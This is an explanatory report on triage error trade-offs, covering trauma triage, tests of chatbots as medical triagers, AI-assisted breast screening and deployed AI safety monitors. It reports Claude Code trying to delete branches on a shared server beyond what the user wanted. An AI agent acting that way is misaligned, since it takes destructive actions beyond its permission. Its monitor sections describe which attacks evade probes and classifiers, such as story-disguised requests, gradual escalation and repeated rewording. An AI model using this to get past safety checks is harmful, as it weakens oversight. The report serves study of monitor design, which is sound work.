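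Late correction therefore probably saves lives, but it reached only 30% of the patients the crews had missed. The share was the same in Pennsylvania, where non-trauma hospitals transferred 30% of patients with moderate to severe injuries and 15% of those with minor ones, according to *Optimal Approach to Improving Trauma Triage Decisions* (2012). Hospital doctors have scans and far more time than an ambulance crew, yet they kept most of the patients they should have transferred under the guidelines. They may have kept some deliberately, for instance when a very frail patient had little to gain from surgery.

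### Deaths after undertriage in France

Ageron, Porteaud and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of under triage on early mortality after major pediatric trauma*, used both correction methods on records of 1,143 injured children in the northern French Alps. Of these, 547 needed specialist care, such as intensive care or a blood transfusion. A third of the 547 were undertriaged, meaning ambulances took them to hospitals other than the region's one top-level children's trauma centre. Undertriage was linked to 3.1 more deaths within 24 hours per 100 children with matching (margin of error 0.8 to 5.4) and 6.0 more with weighting (1.3 to 10.7).

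These rates would mean about 6 to 11 extra deaths among the roughly 180 missed children. Only 19 of all 1,143 children died within 24 hours. Two of the researchers reviewed the 25 deaths in hospital and judged three preventable. The lower estimate is therefore more plausible. Ageron and colleagues note that a few extreme statistical weights can inflate a weighted result, and say they wanted to establish harm, not measure it precisely.

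*Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center* (Abril-Molina, Díaz-Rueda and Ocete-Hita, 2026) found no such harm. Undertriage made no difference to how well children functioned afterwards or how long they stayed. But the study included only children who reached the trauma centre's intensive care unit, so it missed those who died before arrival or were never transferred, who were the most likely to show harm.

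To find the missing deaths, Hamada and colleagues linked trauma-centre records in the Paris region to police reports on road crashes, then searched ambulance archives to find out where the other victims had died. They found 43 deaths in hospitals that were not trauma centres and could not trace another 44, which they counted as deaths outside the trauma centres. They estimated the rate of undertriage leading to death at 0.15%.

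Like the 1.4% miss rate from Germany and Switzerland, that figure is tiny because its denominator is large, in this case everyone whom ambulances took to an ordinary hospital. The 43 are about one in eight of the victims known to have died in a hospital. Neither number measures how many people a trauma centre would have saved. French crews continue resuscitation on the way to hospital even in hopeless cases, so some of the 43 may have had no chance of surviving.

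For patients who lived long enough to be transferred, the Paris study found no sign that the detour did harm. Their adjusted odds of death were 0.80 times those of patients taken straight to a trauma centre. But only nine transferred patients died, and the margin of error runs from 0.3 to 1.9, so the detour could have nearly doubled the odds of death.

*Undertriage of Trauma-Related Deaths in U.S. Emergency Departments* (Holst, Perman and colleagues, 2016) estimated that 44.5% of injured adults who died in US emergency departments in 2010 were at hospitals without a trauma centre. Even in cities, the share was 35.6%. However, some ambulance rules send a patient with a blocked airway to the nearest hospital of any kind, and the records don't show who could have survived a longer journey.

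### What false alarms cost

The cost of over-escalation is easier to count because it appears in hospital bills. *The Cost Of Overtriage* (Newgard, Staudenmayer and colleagues, 2013) covered 301,214 injured patients whom ambulances took to 122 hospitals in the western United States over three years. After adjustment for injuries and other differences, care at a top-level trauma centre cost $5,590 more per patient than care at a hospital without a trauma centre. For patients with minor injuries, the difference was $4,833.

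Of the 248,342 patients who met none of the ambulance guidelines' criteria for a trauma centre, 34.3% still went to a major one. Newgard and colleagues estimated that sending these low-risk patients elsewhere would save up to $136.7 million a year.

Some of the patients counted as false alarms were severely injured, because the guidelines identified only 7,209 of the 12,382 patients with severe injuries. Crews and patients also had other reasons for choosing a hospital, and 7,686 of the severely injured patients went to a major trauma centre. Following the guidelines strictly would therefore have sent 477 fewer of them there over the three years. The estimated savings work out to about $860,000 for each additional severely injured patient missed.

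The real savings would probably be smaller. A trauma centre has to keep surgeons on duty all night whether or not a patient with a sprained wrist comes in, so turning that patient away may save much less than the average bill. Newgard and colleagues could not tell how much of the price difference came from these fixed costs, from extra tests or from treating uninsured people. The estimate also assumes that trauma centres could stay open with less revenue.

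*Costs of Transfer From Nontrauma to Trauma Centers*, a Canadian study of patients with minor injuries, found a much smaller difference. Patients transferred from local hospitals to trauma centres cost 6.5% more over 30 days than similar patients admitted locally. If some of the transferred patients would otherwise have gone home rather than been admitted, the true cost of transferring them was higher.

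### When false alarms delay other patients

Bills leave out the harm that false alarms do to other patients. Suppose a hospital can assess ten patients an hour, and 20 critically injured people arrive at once after an explosion, so they wait an hour on average. If ambulance crews also bring in 20 people with minor injuries labelled as urgent, and staff can't tell the groups apart, the average wait for the critically injured rises to two hours. The same 20 false alarms spread over a quiet week might delay nobody.

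Eric Frykberg, a US trauma surgeon, compared terrorist bombings and found that critically injured survivors were more likely to die where overtriage was higher. This is weak evidence that overtriage causes deaths, because he compared only a small number of bombings and a chaotic response could lead to both poor sorting and more deaths.

*‘Endless variation on a theme’*, a review of triage tools, reports that several UK ambulance services, including London's, adopted revised tools during the Covid-19 pandemic to keep major trauma centres from being overwhelmed. The services kept using the revised tools after the pandemic eased.

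### Working out a threshold from harm and cost

If a catch is worth *V* after paying for the patient's extra care, and a false alarm costs *F*, a triager should escalate a case with probability *p* of being serious when

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F*/(*V* + *F*).

The ratio *V*/*F* is the number of false alarms worth accepting for one more catch. *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for both *V* and *F* in ambulance triage in England. It simulates nine triage tools in a cost-effectiveness model and measures health in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in perfect health. The body that assesses treatments for the English health service usually accepts a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

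The model's published totals imply these approximate averages:

- Each additional severely injured patient treated at a major trauma centre gains 0.36 QALYs and costs £8,100 more, which includes later care for those who survive.
- Each additional patient with lesser injuries costs £230 more. The figure is low because most of these patients are barely hurt, and the model adds a trauma-centre payment only for scores above 8.

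At £30,000 per QALY, the health gain from catching one severe injury is worth 0.36 × £30,000 = £10,800. Subtracting the £8,100 leaves £2,700, which pays for about 12 false alarms at £230 each. The crew should therefore choose the trauma centre whenever the chance of a severe injury is above 1 in 13, or about 8%.

The next table shows what happens as the health service moves to more sensitive tools. It leaves out tools that are poor value at any price. The counts are per 100,000 patients and include patients transferred to the major centre later.

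| Change in the tool's sensitivity | Additional severe cases at the major centre | Additional false alarms | False alarms per additional catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4% to 57.0% | 1,724 | 7,498 | 4 |
| 57.0% to 64.2% | 432 | 3,402 | 8 |
| 64.2% to 87.5% | 1,402 | 11,593 | 8 |
| 87.5% to 90.4% | 174 | 3,843 | 22 |
| 90.4% to 99.8% | 565 | 48,729 | 86 |

If the service accepts at most 12 false alarms per case caught, it should raise its sensitivity no higher than 87.5%. The published model also gives 87.5% at £30,000 per QALY. US surgeons recommend a higher sensitivity, 95%.

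Changing only the value put on a year of healthy life, to £20,000, makes the least sensitive of the nine tools the best choice, even though it initially misses more than 70% of severe injuries. At that value, the health gain from catching a severe injury is worth £7,200, less than the £8,100 it costs, so nothing is left to cover the cost of false alarms.

The best choice of tool also depends on medical assumptions. Pollard and colleagues assumed that only patients with a score of 16 or more benefit from a major centre. If those with scores of 9 to 15 gain even a quarter as much, the best choice at £30,000 is the most sensitive tool, which sends almost everyone to a major centre. The researchers also assumed that severely injured patients are 25% more likely to die within 30 days at a local hospital, a much smaller difference than the Swedish study found. A larger survival benefit would make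 it more valuable to identify these patients. However, the £230 cost of a false alarm leaves out delays to other patients, so it understates the harm when a hospital is busy.

The best tool also depends on how rare severe injuries are and how well the available tools detect them. Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, tested 22 tools on English ambulance records, in which only about 3% of injured patients had major trauma. They scored each tool by its catches minus its false alarms, counting each false alarm as a fraction of a catch. If 6 to 16 false alarms are acceptable per catch, a range that includes the limit of 12 worked out above, the best tool caught 37% of major trauma cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the other patients. The most sensitive tool caught 72% but wrongly flagged 24%. These figures cover the written rules alone, and crews who add their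 own judgement may do better.

Moving the threshold can reduce misses, and so can helping the triager tell serious cases from minor ones. *Optimal Approach to Improving Trauma Triage Decisions* compared hypothetical programmes of each kind for US doctors deciding whether to transfer patients. Better recognition of severe injuries would cost $62,799 per QALY gained. Making doctors more willing to transfer patients would prevent more misses, but each further QALY would cost $104,975. The researchers assumed that better recognition would correct half as many misses as greater willingness and cause no additional false alarms. In their analysis, better recognition remained the better investment even at three times the price of the other programme, provided it prevented at least 40% as many misses.

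## AI systems tested as medical triagers

AI systems now do some of the triage done by nurses, ambulance crews and call handlers, and researchers test them in two main ways. In the first, doctors write descriptions of imaginary patients, agree on how urgent each case is, and compare the AI's advice with their judgement. They can include as many emergencies as they like and change one detail at a time to see whether the advice changes. But written cases can't show how a frightened person would describe their symptoms, or what would happen to that person afterwards.

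In the other, an AI system sorts real patients, and researchers compare their outcomes with those of patients it did not sort. Such trials can count misses that nobody noticed at the time, but they take years, and they need very large numbers of people because serious illness is rare. Researchers have mostly tested chatbots on written cases, while the largest studies of real patients described here come from breast screening.

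### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, about 40 million people were using it every day, according to OpenAI figures in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT Health in its launch week. The study's records list the underlying model as gpt-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5.

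The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They presented each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. For half the cases, three doctors had agreed that only one level was right:

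| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The headline undertriage rate of 52% comes from only four cases and two diagnoses. One was an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved, which ChatGPT Health undertriaged in 28 of 32 responses. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which it undertriaged in 5 of 32. In all 33 misses, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

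In a separate test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery), ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these responses would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses its users' emergencies, because the researchers chose which emergencies to test.

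In the two conditions ChatGPT Health missed, the patient still looked fairly well but could soon get much worse. In the asthma case, it pointed out that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of failing breathing, but then gave reassurance because the patient could still speak in full sentences. More information did not always help, as all five misses of ketoacidosis came when the message included blood test results, which were only moderately abnormal. When ChatGPT Health had only the symptoms, it sent all 16 of these patients to the emergency department.

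Comments from friends and relatives affected the advice in borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two levels of urgency. Some comments played down the symptoms, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and others were false alarms. Advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with a comment and 3.3% without one. Just over half of all shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all shifts that followed a comment stayed within the range the doctors accepted. In clear-cut cases, comments made no significant difference.

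ChatGPT Health also shows some users a banner with a suicide helpline number. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms. It appeared in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results, which don't affect the risk of suicide.

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the banner as inverted because it appeared more often for people who had not thought of a method of suicide than for those who had. In the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to the three scenarios with a method, and in 23 of 96 responses to the three with active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, all the banners came from a single scenario. The counts therefore show that the banner was unreliable, but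 they are weak evidence that it favoured the less serious cases.

### Whether the exam format caused the misses

The test required ChatGPT Health to pick one letter from A to D and told it to choose even if it would normally ask questions first. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, as Pulse Today reported. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested how much the format mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they gave the basic versions of the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

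| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | All cases: advice in the accepted range | Four emergency cases: undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The miss rate in emergencies ranged from 17% to 50% with the same medical facts, and was, surprisingly, lowest in the exam format. Two language models converted each free-text answer into one of the four levels, and they put every answer they counted as a miss in the 24-to-48-hour level. For the asthma case without test results, the tested models had typically told the patient to be seen the same day, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department, but the scale has no same-day level.

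In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers argued from 17 scenarios of their own that natural conversation improves the models' performance. In the asthma scenario, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. The full set of original cases gave the opposite result, and the researchers now say that the general claim does not hold.

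The reply shows that a miss rate from a test like this means little unless readers know the test's format, but the format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's result. In the original format, ChatGPT Health missed 52% of the emergencies and the six models missed 17%. The six models had an easier test, though, since they never saw the versions with comments from friends or obstacles to care. On the basic versions alone, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider the fairer comparison, ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies. But four responses are very few, and they include the only one of 16 in which ChatGPT Health got the symptoms-only asthma case right.

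A better reason to doubt the 52% is that doctors may disagree about the asthma patient. A clinician who reviewed answers for the reply did not think the patient clearly needed an emergency department. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health's miss rate would be 5 in 32, or 16%.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also object that triage is a conversation. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. They want tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted replies.

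Chatbots can also perform worse when they talk with real people. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a randomised study in which 1,298 British adults acted out medical scenarios. The chatbots identified 95% of the conditions when given the full text of a scenario, but only 34% when participants described the scenarios in their own words. That was no better than the result for people who used sources such as a search engine. Participants often left out facts that the chatbot needed.

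### Missed psychiatric emergencies and stated confidence

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that an operator would fail to catch a chatbot's misses by sending a person every case the chatbot is unsure about. The researchers tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases, ranging from people who needed only routine care to those who needed immediate assessment. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. Another model turned each case into a message, typically of more than 500 words, that contained every fact needed to judge the case's urgency.

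The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (margin of error 1.8% to 15.9%). They undertriaged 8.1% of the cases that at least three quarters of a clinician panel had rated as emergencies. Both rates are far below ChatGPT Health's 52%, though the cases and models were different.

The chatbots also stated their confidence, which was high for 95.6% of all ratings, including all 23 missed emergencies. Escalating every case where the chatbot was unsure would have sent about 70 of the 1,665 cases to a person without catching any of those emergencies. Benchmark tests show the same overconfidence, but in triage a mistake could be fatal.

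In many of the missed cases, the chatbot recognised that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect themselves, but chose a less urgent level because they were not suicidal or violent. As with the asthma patient, it gave too much weight to the absence of a classic warning sign.

The chatbots' urgency ratings were more useful than their stated confidence. All 23 missed emergencies received the second-highest rating, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, so an operator who referred every case with one of the top two ratings to a person would have caught them all. The published error rates imply that this would also have referred about 60% of the non-emergencies, because 763 of the chatbots' 786 errors overstated the urgency.

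Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same way and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between urgency levels. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overtriage more. Adjusting the cutoffs for each chatbot improved accuracy without causing more missed emergencies, but the researchers tested this only on reworded versions of the same cases. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells health chatbots and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

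### Systems that err towards caution

OpenEvidence, an AI system that searches medical literature for doctors, also tended towards caution. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave it the same 960 prompts that ChatGPT Health had received:

| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies undertriaged, all | 52% | 12.5% |
| Emergencies undertriaged, symptoms only | 47% | 25% |
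| Emergencies undertriaged, with test results | 56% | 0% |
| Patients who could stay at home, overtriaged | 65% | 68% |

Comments from friends or relatives did not affect OpenEvidence's advice. Since the format was the same, the difference in missed emergencies must come from the systems or from chance. But the test used the same four emergency cases, so OpenEvidence's lower rate may not apply to other conditions.

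OpenEvidence declined to choose a triage level in 65 of the 960 responses. A hospital could treat these refusals as requests for human help, but all of them concerned patients who needed only home care or a routine appointment. Like the psychiatric chatbots' stated confidence, the refusals did not identify the dangerous mistakes, so escalating the 65 cases would have given doctors more work without catching any missed emergencies.

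Newer models still miss serious cases, and some miss many more than others. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. It reports undertriage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1.

### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), although very few of the women screened have cancer. The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether an AI system could choose which scans need a second radiologist.

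The AI scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist reads scans that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, reports that this arrangement cut the number of readings by 44.2%. That implies roughly one scan in nine had a second reader.

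To find out what the system missed, researchers counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. The detection rates in the top row come from the review.

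| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its aim, but it did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

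Sensitivity can rise because screening finds more cancers, even if it misses just as many. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 appeared later. The next screening might have found some of the additional cancers anyway, and some might never have caused harm.

MASAI also can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of marking suspicious areas. The marks may have helped radiologists find cancers, while the sorting reduced their work. The AI is also less likely to give its top score to cancers that radiologists miss. In the Norwegian study of different versions of the AI, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the figure for screening-detected cancers to 93.5% but left the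 figure for interval cancers almost unchanged. Some interval cancers are not yet visible at screening, so no reader could find them all.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown that AI increases cancer detection. England began a trial in November 2026 that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

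### PRAIM and its safety net

The German study PRAIM used AI to flag both normal-looking and suspicious scans. It followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists still read every scan, and each could choose whether to use the AI.

The AI tags the least suspicious scans as "normal", which tells the radiologist that a quick look will probably do. For the most suspicious scans, it has a *safety net*. The radiologist first reads the scan without help. If they see nothing suspicious, an alert appears, shows them where to look and asks them to reconsider. These are the counts for the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the AI:

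| | Number of women |
|---|---|
| Scan tagged as normal | 154,891 |
| Cancers that radiologists found in those scans | 20 |
| Scan suspicious enough for the safety net | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw nothing suspicious, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed their mind | 1,077 |
| Woman called back for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, and called back slightly fewer women. Part of the increase was in very early cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, some of which would never have caused harm.

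Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read and would have missed the 20 cancers they found in those scans, but the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

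Those 20 are probably an undercount of the cancers that the AI wrongly tagged as normal, because radiologists who see the tag may look less carefully and miss some. The software also calculated tags for the comparison group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer. Radiologists there found 25 cancers in 107,164 scans that the AI tagged as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. The gap is barely larger than chance would produce, and the groups weren't identical, but it is consistent with the tag making radiologists miss cancers they would otherwise have found.

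Nobody yet knows how many interval cancers the PRAIM women had or how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists overruled were right. The study was not randomised, and some radiologists used the AI mainly for scans it had tagged as normal, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this statistically. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI.

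*Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, an older Swedish study, found that screening would have missed seven cancers (10.3% of the total) if no radiologist had read the half of the scans that the AI scored lowest. A panel of radiologists judged that six of the seven were clearly visible.

AI can also escalate scans that radiologists have already cleared. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, it picked out women at high risk of cancer despite a normal mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI, a more expensive scan, was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The gain from escalating the women the AI picked was large, but this result does not show how many cancers occurred in women it passed over.

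### Why the screening results are better

Even with AI, screening in the MASAI trial missed about a fifth of the cancers that came to light within two years, a higher miss rate than the psychiatric chatbots had on written emergencies. This still counts as a good result because two radiologists without AI missed about a quarter. The ChatGPT Health test did not compare the chatbot with nurses or doctors, who also miss many serious cases.

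The screening task is also much narrower than triage by chatbot. The AI answers one question about a mammogram, which consists of standard X-ray views. A chatbot has to judge any symptom a user types in, and the user may leave out the most important fact.

The screening AI also produces a score that its makers can tune against past patients' outcomes. Vara trained its models on more than two million images, using biopsies and later screenings to check which scans showed cancer. It then used separate scans to set thresholds so that the AI would tag about 60% as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In use, the figures were 56.7% and 1.5%. The chatbots stated high confidence in nearly every case, so no threshold could have made that confidence useful.

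A tuned threshold may not suit a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, where the scans differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting.

Mistakes by the screening AI also do less harm, because a person still reads every scan. If the AI scores a scan too low, only one radiologist reads it instead of two in MASAI, and radiologists give it less attention in PRAIM. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone to wait two days, there may be nobody else to notice. The screening trials are therefore good evidence for letting AI allocate radiologists' time, but much weaker evidence for letting it clear patients by itself.

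Finally, screening programmes find out about many of their mistakes. Women come back for their next mammogram, and researchers can trace cancers diagnosed in between, including those in scans that the AI scored as low-risk. A company that runs a chatbot usually doesn't learn whether a user the chatbot told to stay at home ended up in hospital, so it can't measure the miss rate from its chat records or tell whether a new threshold has made the rate better or worse.

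## Deployed safety monitors that screen cheaply first

Like a company whose chatbot advises patients, a company that screens conversations for dangerous requests usually doesn't find out what its first screen missed. Still, several companies have published error rates for their monitors, mostly from tests they designed themselves.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In December 2025 they tried it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without changing what users see. It works like this:

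1. While Claude writes an answer, a linear probe reads Claude's activations at every token and scores how harmful the exchange looks. The probe keeps a running average, so one alarming word isn't enough to set it off.
2. If the average stays below a threshold, the user gets the answer and nothing else in the system checks it.
3. If the average passes the threshold, a second classifier reads the question together with the answer so far. Anthropic made this classifier by training Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.
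4. The system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the second classifier's. If the total is too high, the answer stops and the user gets a refusal.

Suppose a student asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Words about toxic gas might push the probe's score over its threshold. The second classifier would then give the exchange a low score, because it is an ordinary safety question and answer. That low score would outweigh the probe's high one, so the student would notice nothing.

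Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 550 (5.5%) to a check that uses more compute, and the full system refused 5 (0.05%). Some of those 5 may have been real attempts to get help with a weapon, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The original version of these classifiers refused 0.38% of traffic. The probe alone raises a false alarm on roughly 1 harmless exchange in 20. Users would not tolerate that many refusals, but a second check doesn't affect them.

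The first stage can easily use most of the monitor's compute because it reads all the traffic. In an earlier design, the first stage was a language model a third the size of the second-stage model, which read about 10% of the traffic. The second stage therefore used 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 units of compute for each unit the first stage used, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. A probe avoids most of that computation because it uses activations Claude has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

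The finished system uses 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's previous classifiers. If the previous classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the model, as the original version did, the new system adds less than 1%.

Its sensitivity is much harder to measure. Anthropic had testers attack the system about 198,000 times over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, defined as a method that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No method worked on all eight.

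In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attacks, the best probe alone let roughly 1.4% succeed. Both results are shares of all attempts, including attempts that may never have got anything dangerous from Claude, so neither is a miss rate for dangerous exchanges. The live trial doesn't provide a miss rate either, because it counted escalations and refusals, and nobody knows how many of the 94.5% of exchanges that the probe cleared were dangerous.

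Anthropic has since used the same arrangement for cybersecurity. In Claude Opus 5, a probe screens every request and sends any it flags to a second model, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe reads only the user's prompt, which can run to a million tokens, and the attack may be a single sentence. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The researchers selected a design that takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

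The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the same prompts at more than 10,000 times the cost.

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests with published jailbreak tricks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
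| Requests that another model had disguised as a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests with very long code | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |

Google could accurately report the same probe's sensitivity at the same threshold as 98% or 58%, depending on which attacks it counted. Some of the test sets are also small. Every published rate for the harmless security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so that set probably contained only 61 conversations.

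To set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of a percentage point of missed attacks. Because ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, this weighting still treats one missed attack as much worse than one false alarm. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, then in every 10,000 requests, one percentage point of false alarms is about 100 requests and one percentage point of misses is a hundredth of an attack. The weights then treat a missed attack as about as bad as 1,000 false alarms. At that attack rate, the probe would raise about 70 false alarms for every attack that arrived.

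A cascade used the probe's classification when the probe's score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining prompts, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its weighted error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The margins of error overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. As in the 2025 academic study of probes, an attack that the probe scores very low never reaches the language model.

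These experiments informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. But the error rates come from the test sets, and the paper's main results don't include sensitivity or false-positive rates for live users.

### OpenAI's topic filter for biology

OpenAI's monitors for biological risk, as Cunningham and colleagues describe them, first use a fast classifier to determine only whether content relates to biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then checks the content that does. A topic is usually easier to recognise than an intention. A request about growing a virus is recognisably biology whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, so a topic filter should miss few openly worded requests. However, it also sends every student's biology homework questions to the second classifier.

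The best-known detection figure is for a reasoning monitor, the kind of check that takes more compute. In April 2025 OpenAI added one to its o3 and o4-mini models to block prompts about biological and chemical threats, and it succeeded 98.7% of the time in tests, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s latest AI models have a new safeguard to prevent biorisks*. Testers had spent about 1,000 hours flagging unsafe conversations to help train it, Nerdschalk reported. OpenAI added the monitor even though neither model had reached the level it classes as High risk for biology, according to its *o3 and o4-mini system card*.

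A block rate means little without a false-positive rate from the same test, because a monitor that blocked every question about biology would score 100%. The 98.7% also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests a topic filter would fail to pass on. Any monitor's detection rate also falls when people reword a request after a refusal. If each new wording had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 wordings would have an almost even chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI acknowledged that users may try again and that it would still need people to monitor for this.

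### Permission checks in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and it sometimes goes further than the user wanted. One user asked it to clean up old branches (separate working copies of the code), and it tried to delete the copies on a shared server. Claude Code originally asked for permission before such steps, but people stopped reading the requests. Users reject only 3% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

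Auto mode, which became the default on most of Anthropic's subscription plans in August 2026, gives the decision to a classifier instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read files go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder. For most other actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

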